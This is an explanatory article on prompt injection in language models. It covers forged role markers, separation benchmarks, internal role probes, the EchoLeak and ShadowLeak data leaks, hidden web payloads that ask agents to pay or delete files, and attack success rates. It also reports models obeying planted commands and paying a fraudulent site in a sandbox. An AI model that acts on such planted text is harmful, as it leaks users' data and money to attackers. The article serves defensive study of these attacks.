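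Mixing commands with content explains the telephone network's weakness very well, because exchanges could not distinguish a caller's 2,600-hertz tone from the network's own. It fits the other cases less neatly. Programs in memory-safe languages avoid buffer overflows even though they keep code and data in the same memory, and a web page can safely carry strangers' text in the same stream as the site's own tags if that text is escaped. SS7 had a separate signaling channel and was still insecure.

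Schneier could reply that escaping and length checks also separate data from commands, using rules instead of wires. That seems fair, but "channel" then means more than a path. In this broader sense, the common fault is that someone entitled only to supply content could produce something the machine would obey.

### Three conditions for a repair

The repairs that worked met three conditions. The receiver of the text or signal enforced the distinction between commands and content, the sender of the content couldn't forge whatever marked a command, and engineers could define the grammar of the commands in advance.

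| Repair | What the receiver enforces | Why content can't pass as a command | What engineers fix in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate signalling | Exchanges take trunk commands only from the signalling link | Callers can't send anything on that link | The list of signals |
| Parameterised query | The database parses the query before it reads the value | The value never goes through the parser | The structure of the query |
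| Escaped web page | The browser displays escaped characters and doesn't obey them | The site has replaced every character that could begin a tag | The characters with a special meaning |
| Memory-safe language | The running program rejects any write that doesn't fit | The input can't reach the return address | The limits of each space in memory |

The doubled apostrophes of 1998 failed the first condition because the web page did the doubling. The database could not check whether the page had done it properly, or whether part of a query had come from a visitor. Laws against blue boxes had the same defect because they relied on callers to obey them.

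Whether a system meets the second condition depends on who might attack it. SS7 met it against someone with a whistle, but not against a dishonest company connected to the network. If its designers had required proof of the sender's identity, an exchange could have rejected commands from a company with no right to give them.

The third condition makes the other two achievable. The developer of the restaurant guide can write the query before anyone visits the site, because every visitor will ask the same question about a different name. Telephone engineers could list every signal one exchange would need to send to another. CERT.at points out that software can recognise SQL or Python and make it harmless, whereas almost any English text could be an instruction to a language model. Schneier thinks current models can't keep instructions and content apart, because people want the text they supply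 to change what the model does. He expects that someone will eventually find a way to separate them.

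## Can a language model tell instructions from content?

Chat models have a rough equivalent of the telephone network's separate signals. Their makers reserve certain tokens to mark where each message begins and who sent it. An application can stop outsiders from producing those tokens. But while the newer exchanges took trunk commands only from the signalling link, a model has learned from examples what its markers usually mean. It often tells instructions from content correctly, but it also relies on wording and position, which outsiders can control, so it makes mistakes that a database running a parameterised query can't.

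### From the inbox to the next token

In the inbox example, the chat template joins everything from the developer's standing instructions to the fetched emails into one string. A simple template, such as one Keshwani quotes in personal notes on chat formats, writes out each message in order as a start marker, the name of the role, the text and an end marker.

A program called a tokeniser cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. For each number, the model looks up a vector, a long row of values that it learned in training. From then on it works only with vectors. Every token in the user's request for a summary and the stranger's request for an invoice has become a vector of the same length.

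The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention updates the vector at every position with information from that position and the ones before it. For position i, the standard version computes a weight aᵢⱼ for every position j up to i and uses the weights to add up vectors v derived from those positions:

```
oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ
```

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the model is about to begin its next action, and one such calculation gives the stranger's request a total weight of 0.5, the user's request 0.3 and everything else 0.2. A model does many of these calculations in each layer, so a large weight in one doesn't decide the outcome. But the formula sets no limit on the weight that text from a tool can receive. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) says that sources with different levels of trust go through the same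 layers, and that no hard boundary in the model's design separates instructions from data.

The assistant can't summarise the emails unless they influence its output, but they can also influence which tool it calls. In the message format that OpenAI (2024) describes, the model can generate both a message's content and the name of the tool that should receive it. The model therefore calls the send tool by predicting tokens, just as it writes a summary.

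Role markers are also tokens with vectors, and they affect the result in the same way as any other token. In training, a model can learn to treat commands differently when they come after a tool marker, but nothing in the calculation forces it to.

### Markers that outsiders can't type

OpenAI introduced its chat format, Chat Markup Language (ChatML), in 2023. Microsoft, which also offered OpenAI's models, told developers that OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt. OpenAI's note on the format, preserved as a copy in *openai's chat markup language* (edwardzjl, 2023), shows the same conversation in two forms. The first is a list that keeps the special tokens as separate items, so the software can't confuse them with a person's text. The second is a plain string, which OpenAI labelled "unsafe" because a user could type the characters of a special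 token and have the software turn them into a real one. OpenAI compared this to SQL injection.

OpenAI hoped that showing the model the source of each piece of text would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". In the same note, OpenAI admitted that it had trained its models on only a few system messages so far, and that they gave much more weight to examples in user messages.

A simple tokeniser setting can stop forged markers from being encoded as real ones. Willison (2024) gives an example with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. By default, its tokeniser turns the characters of the assistant marker into a single reserved token, number 32001. With one option switched on, it turns them into six ordinary tokens, as it would with any other text. If an application encodes all outside text this way, the model will receive only ordinary tokens even when a stranger types a perfect copy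 of a marker. Willison notes that many implementations fail to do this.

This resembles a parameterised query, because the stranger's text can no longer produce the official marker of a command. But the model has no parser to fix the structure in advance, as a database does. It may still treat an imitation of the marker as the start of a new message, or follow a command that has no markers at all.

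### How much a reserved token is worth

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a forged marker's effect comes from the reserved token and how much from its visible text. The researchers put an attacker's order into a simulated tool result and surrounded it with forged markers, so that the tool's message appeared to end and a system message appeared to begin. They tested two versions with identical characters, one in which the markers reached the model as reserved tokens and one in which they reached it as ordinary tokens. Encoding the markers as ordinary text adds 7 to 33 tokens, so the researchers also split some ordinary words in the first version into more tokens to make the two equally long.

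The table gives the share of 400 cases in which the model called the attacker's harmful tool. In the last column, the attacker wrote the role labels as plain words instead of imitating the markers.

| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens | Plain-word labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
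| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

On three of the models, most of the attack's effect came from the reserved token. Qwen3-8B differed because it could recognise the forged message from its text. Suppressing the reasoning it writes before acting widened the gap between the two encodings from 8 to 50 percentage points.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that a model learns to treat a reserved marker's vector as a sign that new instructions may follow, because in later training these markers appear only where a new message begins. They compared three models before and after instruction training, and each favoured the reserved marker more strongly afterwards.

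However, the model responds to a token's vector, not to whether the token is officially reserved. In another test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers left every token in place but replaced the marker's vector with that of the nearest ordinary token. The attack worked 98.4 per cent of the time, as often as with the real marker. Attackers can therefore get around the tokeniser fix by using ordinary tokens, which are available to anyone. When the researchers searched for substitute spellings that used no reserved tokens, the best one brought the attack's success rate to within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the rate without the defence, depending on the model. A parameterised query does not have this weakness, because the database never treats a restaurant's name as a command, however it is spelled.

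The fix is also incomplete in practice. The option in Hugging Face's widely used software covers only the tokens that a model's settings declare special. Among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the company's site, 255 don't give that status to the tokens that mark tool calls or tool results, and tool results are where an agent reads text written by strangers.

These tests used open models that people run on their own servers, and did not directly measure services that accept only text. A gap also appeared when agents worked through complete tasks over several steps. For Qwen3-8B it was about 10 points, close to the 8 points in the single-step test. For the larger Qwen3-32B it was about 7 points, compared with 18 in the single-step test.

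### A score for separation

An application that handled its markers perfectly would still need a model that obeys text in one place and merely processes it in another. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure this. They treat the model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Let s be a task, d the data for it and x a "probe", a short extra request. The separation score is

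```
sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]
```

where D measures how different two sets of likely outputs are, and E is the average over many examples. If x has the same effect in the data as in the instructions, the outputs match and the score is zero. A model that obeys x in one place and only processes it in the other gets a high score.

Nobody can compute this exactly, since a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes whose answers contain a telltale word. In one example, the task is to say whether a text about a product launch is positive, negative or neutral. The text ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is unlikely to appear in a judgement of the text's tone, so if it appears in the output, the model has answered the question. The practical score is based on the probes that the model answers when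 they are among the instructions. It is the share of those probes that the model doesn't answer when they are in the data.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes placed among its instructions. When the researchers move those 80 into the data, it still answers 60. Its separation score is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25 per cent. A second model answers only 40 of the 100 as instructions and 4 of those 40 as data, so it scores 90 per cent. The second model separates better but ignores most of the probes it should answer. Zverev and colleagues therefore also report a utility score, the share of probes a model answers when they are among its instructions, here 80 and 40 per cent.

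They tested nine models on 9,160 examples. The small model Phi-3-mini had the lowest score, 13.3 per cent, and GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent. Gemma-2B had the highest, 73.2 per cent, but its utility was only 36.7 per cent. Newer or larger models often scored lower than their predecessors. The researchers suspect that the weaker models ignored the probe because they struggled to do two tasks at once, not because they recognised it as data.

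The test put the models at a disadvantage because none of them had a separate input for data. The researchers put instructions in the system message and data in the user message, although makers train models to obey users. When the prompt stated which block to obey and which to process, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3 per cent. It still answered hundreds of probes that it should not have answered, and Zverev and colleagues caution that GPT-4 had helped to write the test. The same kind of prompt raised Llama-3 (8B)'s score only from 30.8 to 49.8 per cent. These figures are for models from 2024, but later work has kept the method, including *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes changing how models encode data.

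The score also assumes that a model should never act on a request in the data. That is right when the task is to translate a text or judge its tone. But the score doesn't test the harder case in which the user has told the assistant to do what Priya asks in her email, where ignoring every request in the data would be a failure.

A user who asks for a translation wants the model to translate any instructions in the text, not just avoid obeying them. An assistant that silently dropped the recipe's last line, "Do not translate this note", would look as safe as one that translated it on a test that counts only obeyed commands. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark of tasks in which a model's output shows whether it executed the planted text, processed it or ignored it. Some models with low attack success rates on older benchmarks may therefore be avoiding attacks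 by leaving out part of the user's document.

### Reading the speaker from inside the model

Testing a model's output can't show why it followed a planted command. The model might have misidentified the command as the user's, or it might have correctly identified it as text from a tool and followed it anyway. Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal vectors to try to determine which.

Ye and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the vector at one token and estimates a probability for each role. (It is unrelated to the planted questions that Zverev and colleagues call probes.) They trained it on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in five different labels in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. Because the words were identical under all five labels, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect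 on the vectors. In ordinary conversations, messages with the user label also sound like users, so the classifier could have learned the sound and ignored the label.

The first test used a short conversation about gardening and gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. The classifier gave the model's private reasoning an average reasoning score of 85 per cent with the proper labels, 83 per cent with all labels removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. The classifier's training data included no conversations, yet it responded to the style of the text in the same way as to a label. This suggests that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

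In a second, more realistic test, Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages under tool labels, as if they had come from a web page or email. Across four models, the user score stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, and the tool score never passed 20 per cent. If the labels had determined how the models represented the text internally, the user score should have dropped to almost zero.

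They then tested whether this mattered for attacks. They put one command, which told an agent to send out a secret file, into 212 templates and hid the results in web pages that the agent had to summarise. Some templates explicitly claimed that the command came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the command's user score was in the lowest group and 70 per cent when it was in the highest. The researchers computed the score before the model produced any output. They call the underlying fault role confusion. They also found that models could act on fabricated reasoning in outside text as though it were their own.

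The 1,000 attempts don't establish causation, because a template that makes a command look like the user's could also make it more effective in some other way. But the command never changed, and even among templates that all claimed to speak for the user, higher user scores still went with more success. This makes the explanation more plausible than a correlation alone would.

Like style, a token's position competes with its label. The system score fell steadily as tokens got further from the start of the context, and inserting system labels made no difference. Ye and colleagues propose that this is why long system prompts lose some of their influence.

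The experiments used four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and larger models could behave differently. A linear probe also assumes that each role corresponds to a direction among the vectors, so it would miss any information about the source that a model stored in a more complicated form.

Ye and colleagues' conclusion that style outweighs labels can be reconciled with the tests of forged markers, in which a reserved token could more than double an attack's success, because the two studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues put user-like text under a genuine tool label and measured how the model represented the words. Zhan and colleagues forged the end of the tool's message and the start of another, then measured what the model did next. A reserved marker can be strong evidence to the model that a new message has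 begun without controlling how it represents everything inside that message, so the role probes don't show that models ignore their markers.

### Two sources in one message

Role labels can't help when one message contains text by two writers, because the application labels the whole message as the user's. For example, people often paste an email or some code into a chat, ask for changes and add a remark of their own underneath.

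In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) tested models on 300 editing tasks they had built. Each task had an instruction, a pasted text and a short casual comment that asked for nothing. A model failed if the comment's meaning appeared in the edited text, unless the model also wrote the same thing when the comment was left out. In one task, the user commented "I barely slept last night", and DeepSeek V4 Pro added "After a sleepless night" to the start of the doubts expressed in a pasted technical question.

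All 20 models failed at least sometimes when only a line break separated the paste from the comment. The table shows failure rates for three leading commercial models and for the open models with the highest and lowest rates.

| Model | Line break only | Extra blank line | Markers around the paste | Line break, comment that fits the paste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 56.0% |
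| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 32.3% | 3.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 36.7% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7% | 72.3% | 35.3% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 11.7% | 7.3% | 25.0% |

A blank line, which a human reader might well take as a boundary, didn't significantly reduce the failures in any model. Visible markers around the pasted text reduced them in 19 of the 20. Adding an instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers brought the failure rate to zero in half the models. But with that instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 returned invalid Python in 16 of 50 programming tasks, often because it had copied the marker lines into the program. The markers alone caused no such errors.

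The last column shows how far the models relied on whether a remark seemed to belong with the pasted text. The researchers replaced the casual remark with one that suited the text, such as a code comment after some code. Claude Opus 4.8 had never put a casual remark into the code it returned, but it included 81 per cent of the code-like ones. A person might also hesitate over a code comment typed directly under some code. The replacements differed from the casual remarks in meaning as well as style, so the experiment can't isolate style as the cause, although the result fits Ye and colleagues' finding about text that sounds like a particular role.

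The models mistook the user's own words for content, which is the opposite of the error in prompt injection, and there was no attacker. The tasks were all in English and used only 24 different casual comments, and the scoring may have missed some paraphrases. Still, the comments asked for nothing, so the models can't have failed by giving a stranger too much authority.

Software can sometimes record which text was pasted. Panthi and colleagues report that since September 2026, the VS Code chat box for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has marked any paste of more than 800 characters or two line breaks so that the model can distinguish it from typed text. That threshold would have missed 100 of their 300 examples. Marking pastes also doesn't help when somebody writes a whole message elsewhere, with a quoted email in the middle, and pastes it in all at once.

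### Does the model misread the source or disregard it?

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's incorrect internal representation of who is speaking. Other experiments suggest that a model can contain relevant information and still act against its developer's wishes.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with system and user messages that contradicted each other, for instance by asking for different output formats. Developers generally want models to follow the system message in such cases. Each model followed the instructions at least 94 per cent of the time when there was no conflict. When the messages conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10 per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96 per cent.

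The researchers also put both instructions into a single user message to measure the effect of the label itself. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 29 percentage points less often than it followed the first of the two instructions in the user message. Moving an instruction between roles should have made little difference if the model couldn't tell them apart, so it seems to have distinguished the roles but given the user message priority over the system message. Gemma-4-31B followed the system message 45 points more often than the first instruction in the user message, so training can evidently produce the intended ranking too.

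A classifier could also predict from Llama's vectors, just before Llama answered, which instruction it would follow. The classifier was right 97 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for one that knew only the type of conflict, the style of the wording and which way round the instructions were. When the researchers pushed the vectors in a suitable direction, the share of coherent answers that followed the system message rose from 13 to 53 per cent on four of the conflicts. The experiment shows that the model's choice can be predicted from its vectors, but not whether the model also represented the system message as having more authority.

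Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar gap between information and action. They had models act as customer service agents and sent them attacks and harmless questions. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a classifier could tell the two apart with at least 80 per cent accuracy at every layer. In cases where the model obeyed an attack, the researchers then replaced one vector with the average from cases where it had resisted. This changed little in the first 18 layers, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about 90 per cent of cases.

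The classifier may have picked up only the wording of attacks, so this result doesn't show that the model tracked who wrote them, or that it detected the attack early and complied late. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* warns that a detector trained to spot planted instructions doesn't show that the model recognised one or that the instruction controlled its answer. Wen and colleagues' method also failed on the kind of attack in the inbox example. When the order was inside a retrieved document, their replacement vector worked 43 per cent of the time, and a random vector of the same size did just as well.

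Both kinds of failure probably occur. For agents that read strangers' text, the role probes give the better evidence, and they indicate that the model misidentifies the source. When a developer's and a user's instructions conflict, at least one model appears to distinguish the roles but favour the wrong one. Identifying roles correctly also wouldn't be enough for the assistant in the inbox example, because the colleague's email and the stranger's have the same role.

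A more decisive experiment would change only the model's internal record of a command's source and test whether its behaviour changed. Ye and colleagues measured something like that record but influenced it by rewriting the text around the command. Wen and colleagues and Balp-Straffon and colleagues changed vectors directly, but those vectors reflected resistance to an attack or the winner of a conflict. If correcting the record of the source made agents ignore planted commands, developers would have good reason to focus on marking sources more clearly inside the model. If it made no difference, they would need to change how the model uses a source it has already identified.

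## What has happened in deployed systems?

Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly made commercial assistants leak private data by putting text where the assistants would read it. Criminals have also planted instructions on websites, but there is little evidence so far that anyone has lost money because an AI agent followed them.

### EchoLeak: one email to a Copilot user

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving company emails and documents that seem relevant and adding them to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft that a stranger could exploit this by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

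When Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, the instructions in it led the model to collect sensitive material from elsewhere and put it in a web address. Copilot's software then requested that address automatically, as it would to display an image, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how the researchers got past Microsoft's defences against this. A classifier meant to catch injected prompts missed the email. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but not links written in a less common format. The page could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, so Microsoft's own server delivered the data. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use its legitimate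 privileges on the outsider's behalf. Here the main privilege was Copilot's permission to read whatever the employee could read.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings in June. Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. As far as anyone knows, EchoLeak was only a demonstration by researchers against a real product.

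### ShadowLeak and the agent's own web requests

A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and compiles reports. The researchers connected it to a Gmail account and sent that account an email containing instructions hidden from human readers. The agent searched the inbox for sensitive data and visited a web address that included what it had found. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the visit came from the service's side, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not record it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated tests, but they chose both the email and the contents of the inbox, so the tests show only that it was reliable under those conditions.

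OpenAI has since made it harder for ChatGPT to send data out this way. *ChatGPTやClaudeが知らぬ間に操られる「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の脅威*, from the Japanese technology publisher ITmedia, describes a related attack in which the instructions were on a web page. OpenAI responded with a warning that appears when ChatGPT is about to open an address it hasn't verified.

### Agents that work on the user's computer

ITmedia also describes a demonstration against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can read files on the user's machine. Cowork can load "skills", which are files of instructions for particular jobs. A researcher put malicious instructions in a skill file, and after loading it, Cowork could send the user's local files to an outsider. ITmedia mentions no change by Anthropic in response.

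A skill, like a project's instruction file, is useless unless the agent follows it. Users usually install one without reading every line, so they have to rely on the agent to notice any instructions in it that are unrelated to the job.

The third product in ITmedia's account is the coding agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reported that the agent could carry out instructions in a web page it opened with the editor's built-in browser. ITmedia reports no attack that used this weakness. VS Code now asks the user before fetching an unfamiliar address.

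In July 2026 Manifold Security found a different fault in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but never checks that a person made the click. Another browser extension can fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happens silently if the user has switched on "Act without asking". The fault isn't prompt injection, because no planted text misleads the model. It is more like the blue box, because an outsider can produce a signal that the machine accepts as its owner's.

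### What people have planted on the web

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten examples of instructions for AI systems that it had found on live websites (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*). One included a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for sending it. Another was a request for a secret key, and a third contained a command to delete files.

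Several of the ten look more like jokes or protests than crimes. One site's hidden text forbids AI systems to answer questions about the page, citing copyright, and suggests a poem about corn instead. Another instructs them to insert the word "cows" repeatedly into any summary. The request for a secret key also mentions a "flag", which is what players look for in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle.

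Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he documents no agent doing this. In its marketing, Forcepoint goes further and calls the ten texts "working attacks". The evidence supports only the claim that people had put the texts on public websites.

Google searched for similar text in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in two to three billion web pages a month. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI systems stay away or add context to their summaries. Only a few texts tried to steal data, and those were crude. Google saw a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but didn't say how many texts the category contained. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares the two companies' reports and notes that neither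 found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Both companies sell security products or AI systems, so an independent count is useful. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators had planted four-fifths of the instructions themselves. The most common was a request for random numbers. Across all their sources, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of cases. This repetition could come from organised tools, as Forcepoint infers from shared wording, or from people copying a popular trick.

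The count is a minimum. A search for known phrases will miss instructions in unusual wording or another language, and pages that show instructions only to AI visitors. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, which is the route EchoLeak used.

### Did the planted text work?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four forms. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Small models were the most susceptible, following the instruction in 8 per cent of runs when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models with undisclosed designs followed it in 5 of 800 runs.

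Models obeyed the planted instructions 3.9 per cent of the time when given the page as plain text and 0.2 per cent when given the raw response from the website. The form of the page mattered because most of these instructions sit in parts that a browser doesn't display. Plain text removes the markup that hides them, so they look like any other sentence. But the raw responses were so long that a quarter of those runs ended in an error, so some of the apparent resistance was failure to finish. In six cases a model identified the planted instruction as an attack and followed it anyway. The models only had to summarise, so the experiment can't show what an agent with a payment tool would have done.

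In mid-2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, described a website that posed as the documentation for a Python package. Hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and directed them to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The site also asked human visitors to pay. Zscaler linked it to ten code repositories that led to similar pages. Unlike most of Google's examples, this was plainly an attempt at fraud.

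Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sandbox, so no real money moved. A second website impersonated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, with hidden text that presented its address as the official one. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, no model treated the fake as official. Without it, GPT-5.4 did so in one arrangement of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

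It is much less clear whether the first campaign earned anything. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's evidence doesn't show this. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier schemes. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* quotes a Zscaler director who suspects that the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. A low price would also make a theft easy to overlook, so the lack of reported losses is weak evidence that none occurred.

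### How often attacks succeed against current models

Developers and testing companies measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts were allowed, what task the model was doing, and whether extra safeguards were running, such as filters that screen what the model reads.

The newest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give some of its results. Anthropic also used a Gray Swan benchmark in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report released with the model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces those figures.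 VentureBeat reports earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic broke down by setting and safeguards.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate | Extra safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | Not stated |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 64.7% | Not stated |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | Not stated |
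| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 1 | 0.2% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 15 | 2.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | 15 | 20.0% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, February 2026 | 200 | 0% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, February 2026 | 1 | 17.8% | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, February 2026 | 200 | 78.6% | Off |
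| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, February 2026 | 200 | 57.1% | On |

A single figure is a poor measure of how well a model resists attacks, because the result can depend on the task. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but most attackers succeeded, given enough attempts, when it was operating a computer through its screen.

OpenAI's latest figure is harder to interpret. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that the company published that score on 7 October, which would mean that about 2.9 per cent of the test attacks succeeded. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had published one score for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, against known attacks on connected services, without showing how it changed over repeated attempts. If OpenAI measured GPT-6 Sol the same way, its result isn't comparable with the 15-attempt figures. OpenAI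 wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests, and it trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests no longer reveal.

The best results are impressive, but they don't show that the problem is gone. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if 2.3 per cent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include no vulnerable ones about one time in twenty. The tests also cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

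Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model, though it works closely with the industry. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it built 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did worst on injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public attack competition whose organisers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes. A rival, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, claims to be the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. This is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's tracker, which lists an attack success rate of 2.5 per cent within 15 attempts for that model.

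### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. An attacker fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63 per cent. For a success rate p and n attempts, the formula is:

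```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

Real prompt injection attempts are not independent of one another. In a Gray Swan test of the older Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 per cent after 10 attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

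One likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard targets. If half of the attempts succeed in one scenario out of ten and none succeed in the other nine, the average success rate for a single attempt is 5 per cent. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the easy scenario but failed in the others, so the overall rate is only about 10 per cent. Repeating nearly the same text against the same model also tends to produce the same failure.

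The formula also does not account for how attackers and vendors respond to earlier attempts. An attacker can study each failure and revise the text, so later attempts are better. A vendor that notices the early attempts can block the account or add a filter.

If a million assistants each read one malicious email in a mass attack and the average success rate is 0.2 per cent, the expected number of successes is 2,000, whether or not the attempts are independent. The 0.2 per cent comes from the Opus 5 benchmark, and real emails could succeed more or less often. When the assistants all use the same model, the attempts may be so dependent that one text fails against nearly all of them or works against a large share. An attacker with an account on the same service can find out which before sending anything.

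## Is prompt injection like SQL injection, and can it be fully prevented?

Some assistants are vulnerable even when attacks rarely succeed, so developers would prefer a fix that stops every attack. Parameterised queries are such a fix for SQL injection in databases. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, and if the two vulnerabilities are alike, a similar fix might work for language models. Several researchers argue that this can't work, and some have published proofs.

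### Why the comparison is tempting

The developers of the translation service and the restaurant guide both combined their own text with a stranger's and relied on a boundary between the two that the receiving machine couldn't detect.

David C accepts this much, and he warns that if companies don't design for the risk, prompt injection may lead to a wave of break-ins like the one SQL injection caused. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, as they once did with databases.

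He objects to the comparison because it suggests that a proper fix exists. Security professionals who have worked on websites often assume that the two flaws are conceptually similar, so they may expect such a fix. He warns buyers about any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) agrees, arguing that natural language has no equivalent of the parameterised query. People want a model to be able to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and attackers rely on that ability.

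### Does "only next token" settle it?

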